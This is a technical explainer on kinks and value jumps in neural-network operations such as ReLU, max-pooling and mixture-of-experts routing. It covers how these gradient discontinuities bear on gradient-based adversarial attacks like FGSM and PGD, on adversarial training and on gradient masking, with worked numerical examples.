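# Non-differentiable operations in deep networks, and why jumps in the gradient matter for attacks

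## Background: gradients, kinks and the attacks that use gradients

A deep neural network is a composition of many simple operations, and some of the most widely used have no derivative at certain inputs. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, has no derivative at zero. Max-pooling, which keeps only the largest number in a small window of an image, has no derivative where two entries tie for the largest. The network's output is still continuous at such inputs, but its gradient, the vector of partial derivatives, can jump from one value to another.

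These jumps matter for security because the standard attacks on image classifiers use gradients, as does adversarial training, the most common defense against them.

### Two gradients of the same loss

A classifier with weights $\theta$ takes an input $x$, such as an image of $d$ pixel values, and returns a score for each class. The loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ is a single number that is small when the correct label $y$ scores well above the others. Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, $\nabla_\theta L$, which gives the rate at which the loss changes with each weight while the image is fixed. Gradient descent uses these rates to adjust the weights and lower the loss. An attacker who can alter the image but not the weights needs the input gradient, $\nabla_x L$, which has one entry per pixel. Backpropagation computes both gradients by applying the chain rule backwards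 through the layers. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced a fast attack that uses backpropagation to compute only one input gradient per image.

A ReLU sits at its threshold along one surface in the space of weights (for a fixed image) and along a different surface in the space of images (for fixed weights). Training changes the weights and an attack changes the image, so a finding about one may not hold for the other.

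### Smooth functions, kinks and value jumps

In optimisation theory a function $f$ is smooth when its gradient is Lipschitz, which means that for some finite $L$ and all points $a$ and $b$,

$$\|\nabla f(a) - \nabla f(b)\| \le L\,\|a - b\|.$$

(The constant $L$ is unrelated to the loss, though both are customarily written with that letter.) Softplus, $\log(1+e^z)$, is a smooth version of ReLU. It satisfies the condition with $L = 1/4$, because its slope changes by at most $1/4$ per unit of $z$.

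The absolute value $|z|$ fails this condition. It is continuous, but its slope changes from $-1$ to $+1$ at zero. A point like this is a kink, and the difference between the gradients on its two sides is the gradient jump, which is 2 here. ReLU, $\max(0,z)$, has a kink at zero with a gradient jump of 1. No finite $L$ works for ReLU, because its slope changes by 1 between $-t$ and $t$, a distance of $2t$. $L$ would therefore have to be at least $1/(2t)$, which grows without limit as $t$ shrinks.

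A step function, which is 0 for negative $z$ and 1 for positive $z$, has a value jump, meaning that its output is discontinuous. Its derivative is zero everywhere except at the step, where it does not exist, so the gradient gives no information about where the step is or whether it goes up or down. A kink is much milder because there is a correct slope on either side of it.

Smoothness limits the error in using a gradient to predict a function's value at nearby points. If $f$ is smooth, the straight-line prediction $f(x) + \nabla f(x)\cdot\delta$ differs from the true value $f(x+\delta)$ by at most $\tfrac{L}{2}\|\delta\|^2$, so a small enough step along the gradient is certain to make progress. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) write in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* that convergence proofs assume smoothness to get this guarantee. ReLU networks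 are not smooth, so some theorists use a weaker condition. *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (2020) allows the gradient to change by $L$ times the distance plus a constant $C$, which bounds the gradient difference around non-smooth points and does not shrink as the step gets shorter. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) also adds such a constant.

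### Activation patterns and linear regions

For a given input, every ReLU in a network is either on (passing a positive value through) or off (outputting zero). Together these states form the activation pattern, which in a network with max-pooling also includes which input is largest in each window. The set of inputs that share one pattern is commonly called a linear region. In *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) instead call these sets activation regions and reserve "linear region" for the pieces of input space that remain after removing every point where the gradient is discontinuous. The two kinds of region can differ, for example when a whole layer outputs zero and many patterns give the same function, but for generic weights the number of each is very similar.

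Within one region the network reduces to a single affine function. Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2018), in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, write it out. For a network with $k$ hidden layers and weight matrices $W^{(1)},\dots,W^{(k+1)}$, the class scores are $Vx + a$ with

$$V = W^{(k+1)}\,\Sigma^{(k)}\,W^{(k)}\cdots\Sigma^{(1)}\,W^{(1)},$$

where each $\Sigma$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every unit that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off. When the input crosses into the next region a unit switches, one diagonal entry flips, and $V$ generally changes all at once. The loss adds a smooth function (usually softmax followed by cross-entropy) on top of the scores. Its gradient therefore drifts gradually inside a region and jumps at the border.

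The border where a first-layer unit switches is a flat hyperplane. A deeper unit switches along a surface that Hanin and Rolnick call a bent hyperplane, because it can bend where it meets the surface of an earlier unit. For generic weights, each of these surfaces in a $d$-dimensional space has dimension $d-1$, so it has zero volume (measure zero). This means that boxes of arbitrarily small total volume can cover any bounded piece of it, and that a point drawn from a continuous probability distribution lands on it with probability zero. Croce and colleagues therefore assume that an input does not lie on a border, which they note is almost always true.

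An input can still lie very close to one. If $z_j(x)$ is the number that enters ReLU $j$, the distance from $x$ to the nearest border is, by a lemma in the same paper,

$$d_B(x) = \min_j \frac{|z_j(x)|}{\|\nabla z_j(x)\|_q},$$

where the choice of norm $q$ depends on how one measures distance ($q=1$ if distance means the largest change to any pixel). The minimum runs over all hidden units, so a single unit near its threshold is enough to bring the border close. In the one-hidden-layer networks that Croce and colleagues plotted, ordinary training left the regions so small that the distance gave no meaningful guarantee of robustness.

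### Attacks that follow the input gradient

In an evasion attack the attacker looks for a small perturbation $\delta$ that makes the classifier err on $x+\delta$. The usual formulation limits the change to each pixel to $\epsilon$ and maximises the loss within that limit:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y).$$

For a deep network this problem is not concave, and nobody can expect to solve it exactly at scale. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the loss with its straight-line approximation at $x$. The best perturbation is then easy to read off, since each pixel should move by the full $\epsilon$ in whichever direction its own partial derivative favours. This is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

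$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big).$$

The approximation predicts that the loss will rise by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute partial derivatives, which can be large for an image with thousands of pixels even if $\epsilon$ is tiny. For logistic regression, which has no hidden layers, FGSM gives the true optimum. For deeper models, it relies on the network being close to linear. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that this assumption works because designers choose units such as ReLU precisely for their linear behaviour. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, FGSM with $\epsilon = 0.25$ raised the error rate of a maxout network to 89.4%. The attack succeeded even though the network had many kinks, which arise because each maxout unit outputs the largest of several linear functions.

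FGSM was built for speed, as *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out, and finding the smallest or most damaging perturbation was never its purpose. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps and computes a fresh gradient at each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y))\big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ moves any pixel that is more than $\epsilon$ from its original value back to the limit. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, start from a random point in the allowed set. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, they trained with seven PGD steps of size 2 and a limit of 8, on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. In a piecewise linear network, PGD can use the new gradient after it enters a new region, while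 FGSM takes its one full step using the gradient of the region where it began.

### Adversarial training and gradient masking

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues state it as a min-max problem,

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big],$$

where $S$ is the set of allowed perturbations. In practice, PGD approximates the inner maximum for each training image, and an ordinary gradient step then lowers the loss on the perturbed images. The choice of inner attack matters a great deal. The accuracies below, in per cent, are those that Mądry and colleagues report for one wide residual network on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8.

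| Training inputs | No attack | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unperturbed | 95.2 | 32.7 | 3.5 |
| Perturbed by FGSM | 90.3 | 95.1 | 0.0 |
| Perturbed by PGD | 87.3 | 56.1 | 45.8 |

The network trained against FGSM looks almost immune to FGSM but has no resistance to PGD. Mądry and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, since FGSM produces a very restricted set of perturbations. The result also fits the definition of gradient masking, in which a model's gradients become useless to an attacker but adversarial inputs still exist. According to *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018), a gradient can be useless because it is too small, is too noisy or points in the wrong direction. One of the paper's examples is a staircase function, whose gradient is zero on the flat parts between steps.

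Masking has misled many evaluations. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a single conference and found that seven relied on masking. Their adapted attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially. They use the term "shattered gradients" for cases where a non-differentiable operation or numerical instability leaves the gradient missing or incorrect. The warning signs they give include a one-step attack that beats an iterative one, and random sampling that finds adversarial inputs where gradient attacks find none. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) still ranks masking among the most common reasons why a defence appears to work and later fails.

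An ordinary ReLU network is a less clear case than a staircase function. Its gradient exists and is correct at almost every input, but it describes the network only very close to that input, and the allowed perturbations may span many linear regions.

### The measure-zero argument

In an appendix, Mądry and colleagues apply Danskin's theorem, a result about differentiating a maximum, which requires a continuously differentiable loss. They acknowledge that ReLU and max-pooling units violate this requirement, but briefly set the difficulty aside because "the set of discontinuities has measure zero" and so, in practice, "we will never encounter the problematic points". The remark concerns the gradient in the weights, but it is just as tempting to apply the same reasoning to an attacker's path through input space.

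Kinks can affect a gradient method even if none of its iterates, the points at which it computes a gradient, lands on one. The method moves in finite steps, and a single step can cross any number of kinks. Assuming that no iterate lands on a kink is a reasonable approximation if the iterates behave like draws from a continuous distribution. On a computer they can do so only approximately, because computer arithmetic uses a finite grid of numbers.

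A one-dimensional example makes the gap visible. Take the loss

$$f(x) = -x + \sum_{k=1}^{9}\max(0,\; x - 0.01k),$$

which has nine kinks, at 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 0.09. An attacker at $x = 0.005$ wants to raise $f$ and may move by 0.05. The gradient there is exactly $-1$, with no ambiguity, so the attacker moves left and gains 0.05. A move of the same size to the right ends at 0.055, having crossed five kinks, and gains 0.075. Every gradient in this story exists and is correct. The attacker still chose the worse direction, because of kinks that no iterate touched. A smooth function with strong curvature could set the same trap, but its constant $L$ would say how short a step has to be to avoid it.

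Cohen and colleagues suspect a related effect in training. Theory predicts that gradient descent becomes unstable once the curvature of the loss passes a threshold set by the step size, but in some networks with ReLU or similar units they saw the instability begin slightly below that threshold. They suggest this may be because even a tiny change in the weights can switch some units, making the local approximation to the loss inaccurate.

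*Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) directly counted the units that cross a kink during an attack on the input. A single FGSM step with $\epsilon = 8/255$ on a simple CIFAR-10 classifier switched 7.73% of the ReLU units and 20.60% of the max-pooling units, and larger perturbations switched more. Yet the effect of non-differentiability on the attacks was generally subtle, around 1%. It seemed to affect FGSM more than PGD, which the paper attributes to PGD's shorter steps switching fewer units at a time.

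## Which operations have gradients that jump, and how large the jump is

In a standard image classifier, only ReLU and max-pooling layers have kinks, which create the borders between linear regions. In *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*, Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019) rewrote each type of layer as an affine function that holds near a given input. Dense and convolutional layers, skip connections, average pooling and batch normalisation (at inference time) are already affine, so their matrices are the same for every input. For ReLU and max-pooling, the matrix depends on the input. The ReLU matrix is the diagonal $\Sigma$ of 0s and 1s, and the max-pooling matrix has a single 1 per window, in the position of the largest entry.

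### A classification of common operations

The table below covers a wider range of operations and sorts them by what jumps. If an operation has a break, the fourth column gives the derivative just before and just after it. In the formulas, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, and $\Phi$ and $\phi$ are the cumulative distribution and density of the standard normal.

| What jumps | Operation | Formula | Derivative | Where it breaks |
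|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | ReLU | $\max(0,z)$ | 0, then 1 | $z=0$ |
| Gradient | Leaky ReLU | $\max(az,z)$ with $0<a<1$ | $a$, then 1 | $z=0$ |
| Gradient | Absolute value | $\lvert z\rvert$ | −1, then 1 | $z=0$ |
| Gradient | Clipping to $[l,u]$ | $\min(u,\max(l,z))$ | 0, then 1; 1, then 0 | $z=l$; $z=u$ |
| Gradient | Hard-swish | $z\,\min(6,\max(0,z+3))/6$ | 0, then −0.5; 1.5, then 1 | $z=-3$; $z=3$ |
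| Gradient | Max-pooling | $\max_i z_i$ | 1 for entry $j$ only, then 1 for entry $i$ only | $z_i=z_j$, both largest |
| Gradient | Maxout | $\max_k (w_k\cdot x+b_k)$ | $w_j$, then $w_i$ | functions $i$ and $j$ tie for largest |
| Gradient | Margin loss | $\max_{l\neq y}s_l-s_y$ | $\nabla s_j-\nabla s_y$, then $\nabla s_i-\nabla s_y$ | wrong classes $i$ and $j$ tie for the top score |
| Second derivative | Squared ReLU | $\max(0,z)^2$ | 0 on both sides (second derivative 0, then 2) | $z=0$ |
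| Second derivative | ELU, parameter 1 | $z$ if $z>0$, else $e^z-1$ | 1 on both sides (second derivative 1, then 0) | $z=0$ |
| Nothing | Softplus | $\log(1+e^z)$ | $\sigma(z)$ | nowhere |
| Nothing | GELU | $z\,\Phi(z)$ | $\Phi(z)+z\,\phi(z)$ | nowhere |
| Nothing | SiLU, or Swish | $z\,\sigma(z)$ | $\sigma(z)+z\,\sigma(z)(1-\sigma(z))$ | nowhere |
| Nothing | Softmax | $p_i=e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$ | $p_i(1-p_i)$ for $z_i$, $-p_ip_j$ for $z_j$ | nowhere |
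| Nothing | Average pooling | mean of $n$ entries | $1/n$ for each entry | nowhere |
| Nothing | Layer normalisation | $(z_i-\mu)/\sqrt{s^2+\varepsilon}$, with mean $\mu$ and variance $s^2$ | continuous if $\varepsilon>0$ | nowhere |
| Value | Rounding | nearest integer to $z$ | 0, then 0 | halfway between integers |
| Value | Top-k selection | $z_i$ if among the $k$ largest, else 0 | 0, then 1 | $z_i$ ties for the last place |
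| Value | JumpReLU | $z$ if $z>\kappa$, else 0 | 0, then 1 | $z=\kappa$ |
| Value | Top-k expert routing | $\sum_{e\in S}g_e(x)E_e(x)$ | gradients of two different mixtures | two experts tie for the last place in $S$ |

Several of these activations are variations on one formula. *JumpReLU* (Erichson, Yao and Mahoney, 2019) writes ReLU as $z\,H(z)$, where $H$ is the step function from 0 to 1. The step happens at $z=0$, so the product does not jump. Replacing the step with a gradual rise from 0 to 1 gives SiLU or GELU, depending on the curve. Moving the step from zero to a positive threshold $\kappa$ gives JumpReLU, whose output jumps from 0 to $\kappa$. *ReMoE* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2024) explains that top-k selection behaves in the same way, except that its threshold is the $k$-th largest value and moves with the input. In both cases, the jump in value equals the threshold.

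Hard-swish has kinks that designers introduced to save computation. *Searching for MobileNetV3* (2019) replaced the logistic function in SiLU with a piecewise linear version because the logistic function takes much more computation on mobile devices, and found no discernible difference in accuracy. Between −3 and 3, the derivative of hard-swish is $(2z+3)/6$, which rises from −0.5 to 1.5. The derivative is 0 to the left of that range and 1 to the right, so the slope drops by 0.5 as $z$ increases past −3 and again as it passes 3.

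Some activations described as smooth have gradients that jump. *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness* (Dang, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2025) lists SELU among its smooth functions. SELU is $\lambda z$ for positive $z$ and $\lambda\alpha(e^z-1)$ for negative $z$, with $\lambda\approx1.0507$ and $\alpha\approx1.6733$. Its slope is therefore about 1.76 just below zero and 1.05 just above, a jump of about 0.71. ELU's gradient also jumps at zero unless its parameter $\alpha$ is 1, because its slope just below zero equals $\alpha$. CELU, a variant that uses $\alpha(e^{z/\alpha}-1)$ for negative $z$, has slope 1 at zero for any $\alpha$.

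*RCR-AF* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes another activation whose gradient jumps. Its formula, $\alpha^{-1}\log(1+e^{-\alpha z})+z$, simplifies to a softplus whose sharpness depends on $\alpha$. This function has no kinks, but the paper also clips its input to the range from $-\gamma/\alpha$ to $\gamma/\alpha$. At the upper limit, the slope falls from $1/(1+e^{-\gamma})$ to 0. With the paper's value of $\gamma\approx66.7$, the gradient jumps by almost exactly 1, the same as for ReLU. This kink is at an input of about 13.3 for $\alpha=5$ and 0.67 for $\alpha=100$, so whether a network reaches it depends on $\alpha$.

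The derivative of squared ReLU is $2\max(0,z)$, which has a kink but no jump, so a single unit is a smooth function with $L=2$. Stacking such layers makes the slopes grow without limit as the input grows, so a deep network of them has a finite $L$ only on a bounded set of inputs, such as images with pixel values between 0 and 1. *Primer* (2021) found that replacing ReLU with squared ReLU in a transformer's feed-forward block was its most effective modification. The Nemotron-3 architecture, which *Training nGPT* (2026) adopts, also uses squared ReLU.

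Layer normalisation belongs to the continuous group only because of its stabilising constant $\varepsilon$. With two entries $t$ and $-t$, the first output is $t/\sqrt{t^2+\varepsilon}$. If $\varepsilon$ were zero, this output would jump from $-1$ for negative $t$ to $+1$ for positive $t$. With $\varepsilon=10^{-5}$, the output and its gradient are both continuous, but the slope at $t=0$ is about 316, so the output still changes very fast there.

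### The size of a gradient jump

Take a network with a single output $F(x)$, such as one class score or the loss, and an input $x_0$ at which exactly one ReLU sits at its threshold while everything else is differentiable. Let $z_i(x)$ be the unit's pre-activation (the number entering it) and $h_i=\max(0,z_i)$ its output. By the chain rule, the gradient near $x_0$ is

$$\nabla F = r(x) + s_i\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial h_i}\,\nabla z_i,$$

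where $s_i$ is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off, and $r(x)$ collects all the paths from input to output that do not go through unit $i$. As $x$ approaches $x_0$, the terms $r$, $\partial F/\partial h_i$ and $\nabla z_i$ tend to the same values from either side, because $h_i$ is continuous and no other unit switches. Only $s_i$ differs. When the unit switches on, the gradient therefore changes by

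$$\Delta = \frac{\partial F}{\partial h_i}\,\nabla z_i .$$

When a ReLU unit switches on, the gradient of the network's output with respect to each pixel jumps by the sensitivity of that output to the unit's output, through all the later layers, multiplied by the sensitivity of the unit's input to the pixel. For other activations, the jump is this product times the change of slope at the kink, which is $1-a$ for leaky ReLU with slope $a$ on the negative side, 2 for the absolute value and −0.5 at either kink of hard-swish.

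For max-pooling, let $m$ be the output of a window whose winner changes from entry $j$ to entry $i$. The path through the window contributes $(\partial F/\partial m)\nabla z_j$ before the change and $(\partial F/\partial m)\nabla z_i$ after it, so

$$\Delta = \frac{\partial F}{\partial m}\,\big(\nabla z_i-\nabla z_j\big).$$

ReLU is the special case in which entry $j$ is the constant 0. The same formula covers maxout, whose entries are linear functions of the layer's input, and margin losses, where the entries compared are the scores of the wrong classes. A margin loss is positive when some wrong class outscores the correct one, so it is a natural objective for an attacker. Its kinks remain even if the network uses only smooth operations.

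These changes are always perpendicular to the boundary. A ReLU boundary is the set where $z_i=0$. Since $z_i$ does not change along that set, $\nabla z_i$ is perpendicular to it, and so is $\Delta$, which is a multiple of $\nabla z_i$. The pooling boundary is the set where $z_i-z_j=0$, and $\nabla z_i-\nabla z_j$ is perpendicular to it for the same reason.

This explains why the output stays continuous. In a piecewise linear network, let $F_{\text{off}}$ and $F_{\text{on}}$ be the affine functions on the two sides of a ReLU boundary, each extended across it. Their difference is

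$$F_{\text{on}}(x)-F_{\text{off}}(x)=\frac{\partial F}{\partial h_i}\,z_i(x),$$

which is zero everywhere on the boundary. If $\Delta$ had any component along the boundary, the two functions would drift apart as $x$ moved along it, and the output would break.

By the same equation, an attacker who uses the old gradient to predict the output at a perpendicular distance $t$ beyond the boundary is wrong by $\|\Delta\|\,t$. Halving $t$ halves this error from the kink, but it cuts the error bound for a smooth function, $\tfrac{L}{2}t^2$, to a quarter.

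In a network with one hidden layer, $\Delta$ is the same at every point of a unit's boundary. Lindsey (2026), in *The Geometry of Limits in ReLU Network Function Spaces*, writes the output of such a network as

$$G(x)=B+Ax+\tfrac12\sum_j v_j\,|u_j\cdot x+b_j|,$$

where $u_j$ and $b_j$ define a hyperplane and $v_j$ has one entry per output. The slope of the absolute value changes by 2, so the matrix of partial derivatives changes by $v_ju_j^{\top}$ across hyperplane $j$, wherever the crossing happens. In a deeper network $\partial F/\partial h_i$ depends on which later units are on, and the jump can differ from one part of a boundary to another.

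A unit's position in the network also affects the size of its jump. *On variation of gradients of deep neural networks* (2018) uses the difference between the gradients of two adjacent linear regions in place of the second derivative, which is zero inside every region. It argues that the differences caused by units in the narrowest layer dominate the others. This fits the formula, because each unit in a narrow layer tends to carry more of the signal.

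In a hidden layer of 1,000 units, switching one unit changes the gradient by 4 or 5% of its length, by a rough estimate. This assumes that half the units are on and that their contributions to the gradient have equal length $c$ and unrelated directions, so the gradient has length about $c\sqrt{500}$, or $22c$. If a step switches 77 units, close to the 7.73% of ReLU units that switched in the FGSM experiment on CIFAR-10, the total change is about $c\sqrt{77}$, or 40% of the gradient's length. Trained networks do not satisfy these assumptions exactly, but the estimate shows how small jumps can add up over one step.

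The loss can also shrink every jump without making any of them less important. With two classes and cross-entropy loss, the input gradient of the loss is the gradient of the score difference multiplied by the probability of the wrong class. When the network is confident in the correct class, the gradient and its jumps are therefore both small. FGSM uses only the signs of the partial derivatives, so a jump's effect on the attack depends only on its size relative to the gradient.

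The same geometry holds in weight space. *Branch Geometry and Finite-Radius Sensitivity of Hard-ReLU Training* (Li, Zhou and Yan, 2026) studies gradient descent on the one-parameter loss $\tfrac12(\theta-4)^2+\tfrac12(\max(0,\theta)+3)^2$. As $\theta$ rises through zero, the downhill slope falls from 4 to 1. A run that starts slightly lower can cross zero one update later, and so uses the steeper slope once more. In the paper's example, runs from two nearby starting points activated the ReLU at steps 72 and 73. The run that activated it later ended with the lower loss, the opposite of the result predicted from the derivative of the training run.

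### A two-unit network in numbers

Consider a network with two inputs, two ReLU units and one output:

$$z_1=x_1+2x_2-1,\qquad z_2=3x_1-x_2+0.4,\qquad F=2\max(0,z_1)+\max(0,z_2).$$

At the point $(0.60, 0.20)$, the first unit is at its threshold and the second is on. The next table shows this point and one point on each side of the boundary.

| | First unit off | On the boundary | First unit on |
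|---|---|---|---|
| Input $(x_1,x_2)$ | (0.59, 0.18) | (0.60, 0.20) | (0.61, 0.22) |
| $z_1$ | −0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| $z_2$ | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.01 |
| Output $F$ | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.11 |
| Gradient of $F$ | (3, −1) | undefined | (5, 3) |

The output changes gradually, but the gradient changes by $(2,4)$. The formula gives the same result, since the output weight of the first unit is 2 and the gradient of $z_1$ is $(1,2)$. The jump has length 4.47, so it is longer than the gradient on the off side (3.16).

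The direction $(2,-1)$ runs along the boundary and leaves $z_1$ unchanged. The slope of $F$ in that direction is $3\times2+(-1)\times(-1)=7$ with the gradient from the off side, and $5\times2+3\times(-1)=7$ with the gradient from the on side. In the direction $(1,2)$, perpendicular to the boundary, the slope rises from 1 to 11. The gradient therefore jumps only in the perpendicular direction. The jump also reverses the sign of the partial derivative with respect to $x_2$, so FGSM would lower $x_2$ on one side and raise it on the other.

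Max-pooling the same two pre-activations, with $F=2\max(z_1,z_2)$, moves the kink to the line where $z_1=z_2$. The gradient is $(6,-2)$ where $z_2$ is larger and $(2,4)$ where $z_1$ is larger. Subtracting the first gradient from the second gives $(-4,6)$, which is twice $(1,2)-(3,-1)$, in agreement with the pooling formula. This jump is perpendicular to the line of ties, $-2x_1+3x_2=1.4$.

### Value jumps in expert routing

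A mixture-of-experts layer contains several alternative sub-networks, the experts, and a router that scores them for each input. Under top-k routing the layer runs only the $k$ experts with the highest scores and returns a weighted sum of their outputs. In the version that Tran Huu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) analyse in *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, the weight of a selected expert is

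$$g_e=\frac{e^{z_e}}{\sum_{j\in S}e^{z_j}},$$

where $z_e$ is the expert's score and $S$ is the set of selected experts.

Suppose that expert $j$ holds the last place in $S$ and expert $i$, just outside it, draws level. At the tie $z_i=z_j$, so exchanging one for the other leaves the denominator unchanged. The other selected experts keep their weights, and expert $i$ takes over exactly the weight $g$ that expert $j$ had. The output of the layer therefore changes by

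$$g\,\big(E_i(x)-E_j(x)\big).$$

For example, with $k=2$ and scores of 2, 1 and 1, the layer selects one of the two tied experts and gives it a weight of 0.269. If the tied experts output 4 and −1, replacing one with the other makes the layer's output jump by 1.34. With $k=1$, the selected expert has a weight of 1, so the layer's output switches from one expert's output to the other's. Wang and colleagues describe a common variant that applies softmax to all the scores before the selection. In their example with two experts and $k=1$, a shift in the probabilities from (0.51, 0.49) to (0.49, 0.51) changes the weights from (0.51, 0) to (0, 0.51).

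The two experts can give different outputs at a tie, so this break differs from a kink, where the two sides always meet. Tran Huu and colleagues observed the break in a four-layer model trained on CIFAR-10, with 32 experts and $k=4$. They moved an input across a routing boundary in the third layer, making the move shorter and shorter. The difference between the outputs on the two sides did not shrink to zero, but it did once they smoothed the router. They had chosen an input with a large gap, so the experiment shows that such jumps exist in a trained network, but not how large they typically are.

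The gradient does not indicate when a routing jump is near. *Router Drift Control* (2026) derives the derivative of the layer's output $o$ with respect to a router score, with the selected set held fixed. It is $g_j(E_j-o)$ for a selected expert and zero for any other. An expert just outside the set therefore has no influence on the gradient until the input crosses the tie, when it enters with its full weight.

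If every expert runs and softmax sets the weights, a routed layer's output is continuous as long as the experts are, but it can be steep near a tie. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Mixture of Experts* (2022) finds that when two experts have equal weights, the router adds a term to the layer's sensitivity that is proportional to the difference between their outputs, with a factor of $\tfrac14$. This factor is the derivative of the logistic function at its midpoint.

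Wang and colleagues instead weight each expert by a ReLU of its score, so an expert's weight is zero when it enters or leaves the sum. This design, which they call fully differentiable, removes the jump in value but not the jump in gradient, because the slope of ReLU changes from 0 to 1 at zero. When an expert switches on, the gradient of $F$ changes by $\big(\tfrac{\partial F}{\partial o}\cdot E_e(x)\big)\nabla z_e$, where $o$ is again the output of the layer.

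### When a jump vanishes

A unit can switch without changing the gradient, because the jump $\Delta=(\partial F/\partial h_i)\nabla z_i$ is zero when either factor is zero. *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation* (2019) accordingly says only that a jump may occur when a pre-activation changes sign.

The downstream derivative is zero if the unit's outgoing weights are zero or if every later unit it feeds is off. Suppose the output $F$ of the two-unit network passes through another ReLU, giving $\max(0,F-5)$. At the boundary point in the table, $F$ is 2, so the new unit is off and the jump disappears. Farther along the same boundary, where $F$ exceeds 5, the jump returns at full size.

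A unit may also be always on or always off over the inputs that matter. If pixel values lie between 0 and 1, a unit with pre-activation $x_1+x_2+0.5$ is always on, so it acts as a linear function. For an evasion attack, the inputs that matter are those within $\epsilon$ of the original. In the example above, at least one input must change by at least $0.05/3\approx0.017$ to reach the first unit's boundary from $(0.59, 0.18)$, so an attacker with a smaller $\epsilon$ cannot reach the kink.

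In some units, the jump is multiplied by a factor that is zero at the boundary. A ReGLU unit computes $\max(0,u)\,v$, where $u$ and $v$ are two linear functions of the layer's input, and the unit's gradient jumps by $v\,\nabla u$ when $u$ crosses zero. *Primer* points out that the unit becomes squared ReLU if the two functions have the same weights. Then $v=u$, so the jump is zero at the boundary and squared ReLU has a continuous gradient.

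Two jumps can cancel. The expression $\max(0,z)-\max(0,-z)$ contains two ReLU units that switch at the same place, but it equals $z$ and has no kink. Exact cancellation needs a special arrangement of the weights, because for generic weights no two units share a boundary. Lindsey calls a hyperplane a "visible bend" only if the derivative changes across it. Dereich and Kassing show that a function with $q$ visible bends and a single output needs at least $q$ hidden units, and sometimes $q+1$ or $q+2$, and Lindsey extends this result to several outputs. The extra units supply a linear term that the others cannot produce.

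## How common the jumps are across weights, inputs and architectures

The kinks of a ReLU network form thin surfaces for almost every choice of weights, and in a large network a typical input is extremely close to a kink. Many newer architectures have no kinks, but some of these have jumps in their output value instead.

### Almost every choice of weights

Grigsby and Lindsey (2020), in *On transversality of bent hyperplane arrangements*, prove that for any fully connected ReLU architecture with one output and no skip connections, almost every choice of weights and biases gives a network that is both generic and transversal. A network is generic if the hyperplanes of the units in each layer are in general position, meaning that any $p$ of them meet in a set of dimension $n-p$, where $n$ is the number of inputs to the layer, and do not meet at all if $p>n$.

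The layers before a unit cut the input space into finitely many polyhedral cells (including their faces, edges and corners), and the unit's pre-activation is affine on each cell. A network is transversal if no unit's pre-activation is zero throughout any of these cells. In a transversal network, the bent hyperplanes coincide with the borders of the activation regions and have one dimension less than the input space.

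A counting argument shows why so few choices fail. Suppose every parameter is fixed except the bias of one unit. The unit's pre-activation is constant on only some of the cells, and on each of those exactly one bias value makes it zero. So only finitely many bias values fail, and a bias drawn from a continuous distribution avoids them with probability one.

Grigsby and Lindsey give an example of a network that does fail. Its first layer has two units, which output $\max(0,x_1)$ and $\max(0,x_2)$, and its second layer has a single unit. With equal weights, that unit's pre-activation is

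$$z=\max(0,x_1)+\max(0,x_2)+b.$$

If $b=0$, then $z$ is zero wherever neither input is positive, so the unit's "bent hyperplane" fills a quarter of the plane. If $b=-0.1$, it is a bent line that runs diagonally from $(0,0.1)$ to $(0.1,0)$, with a horizontal ray continuing from the first point and a vertical ray from the second. If $b=0.1$, the unit is always on and has no border.

Biases of exactly zero are common because many programs start training with them. With zero biases, every unit in a layer sits exactly at its threshold whenever the whole previous layer is off. For a given non-zero input and a random first layer of $n$ units with no biases and weights distributed symmetrically around zero, all the units are off with probability $2^{-n}$, which is 1 in 4 for two units but about $5\times10^{-20}$ for 64.

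Even in the example with $b=0$, the network's output has no kink inside the quadrant, because it is constant there. For any weights, the kinks in the output can only lie on the borders of finitely many linear regions, so they have measure zero. The theorem about almost every choice of weights shows that the individual units are also rarely at their thresholds, which matters because backpropagation needs a slope for every unit.

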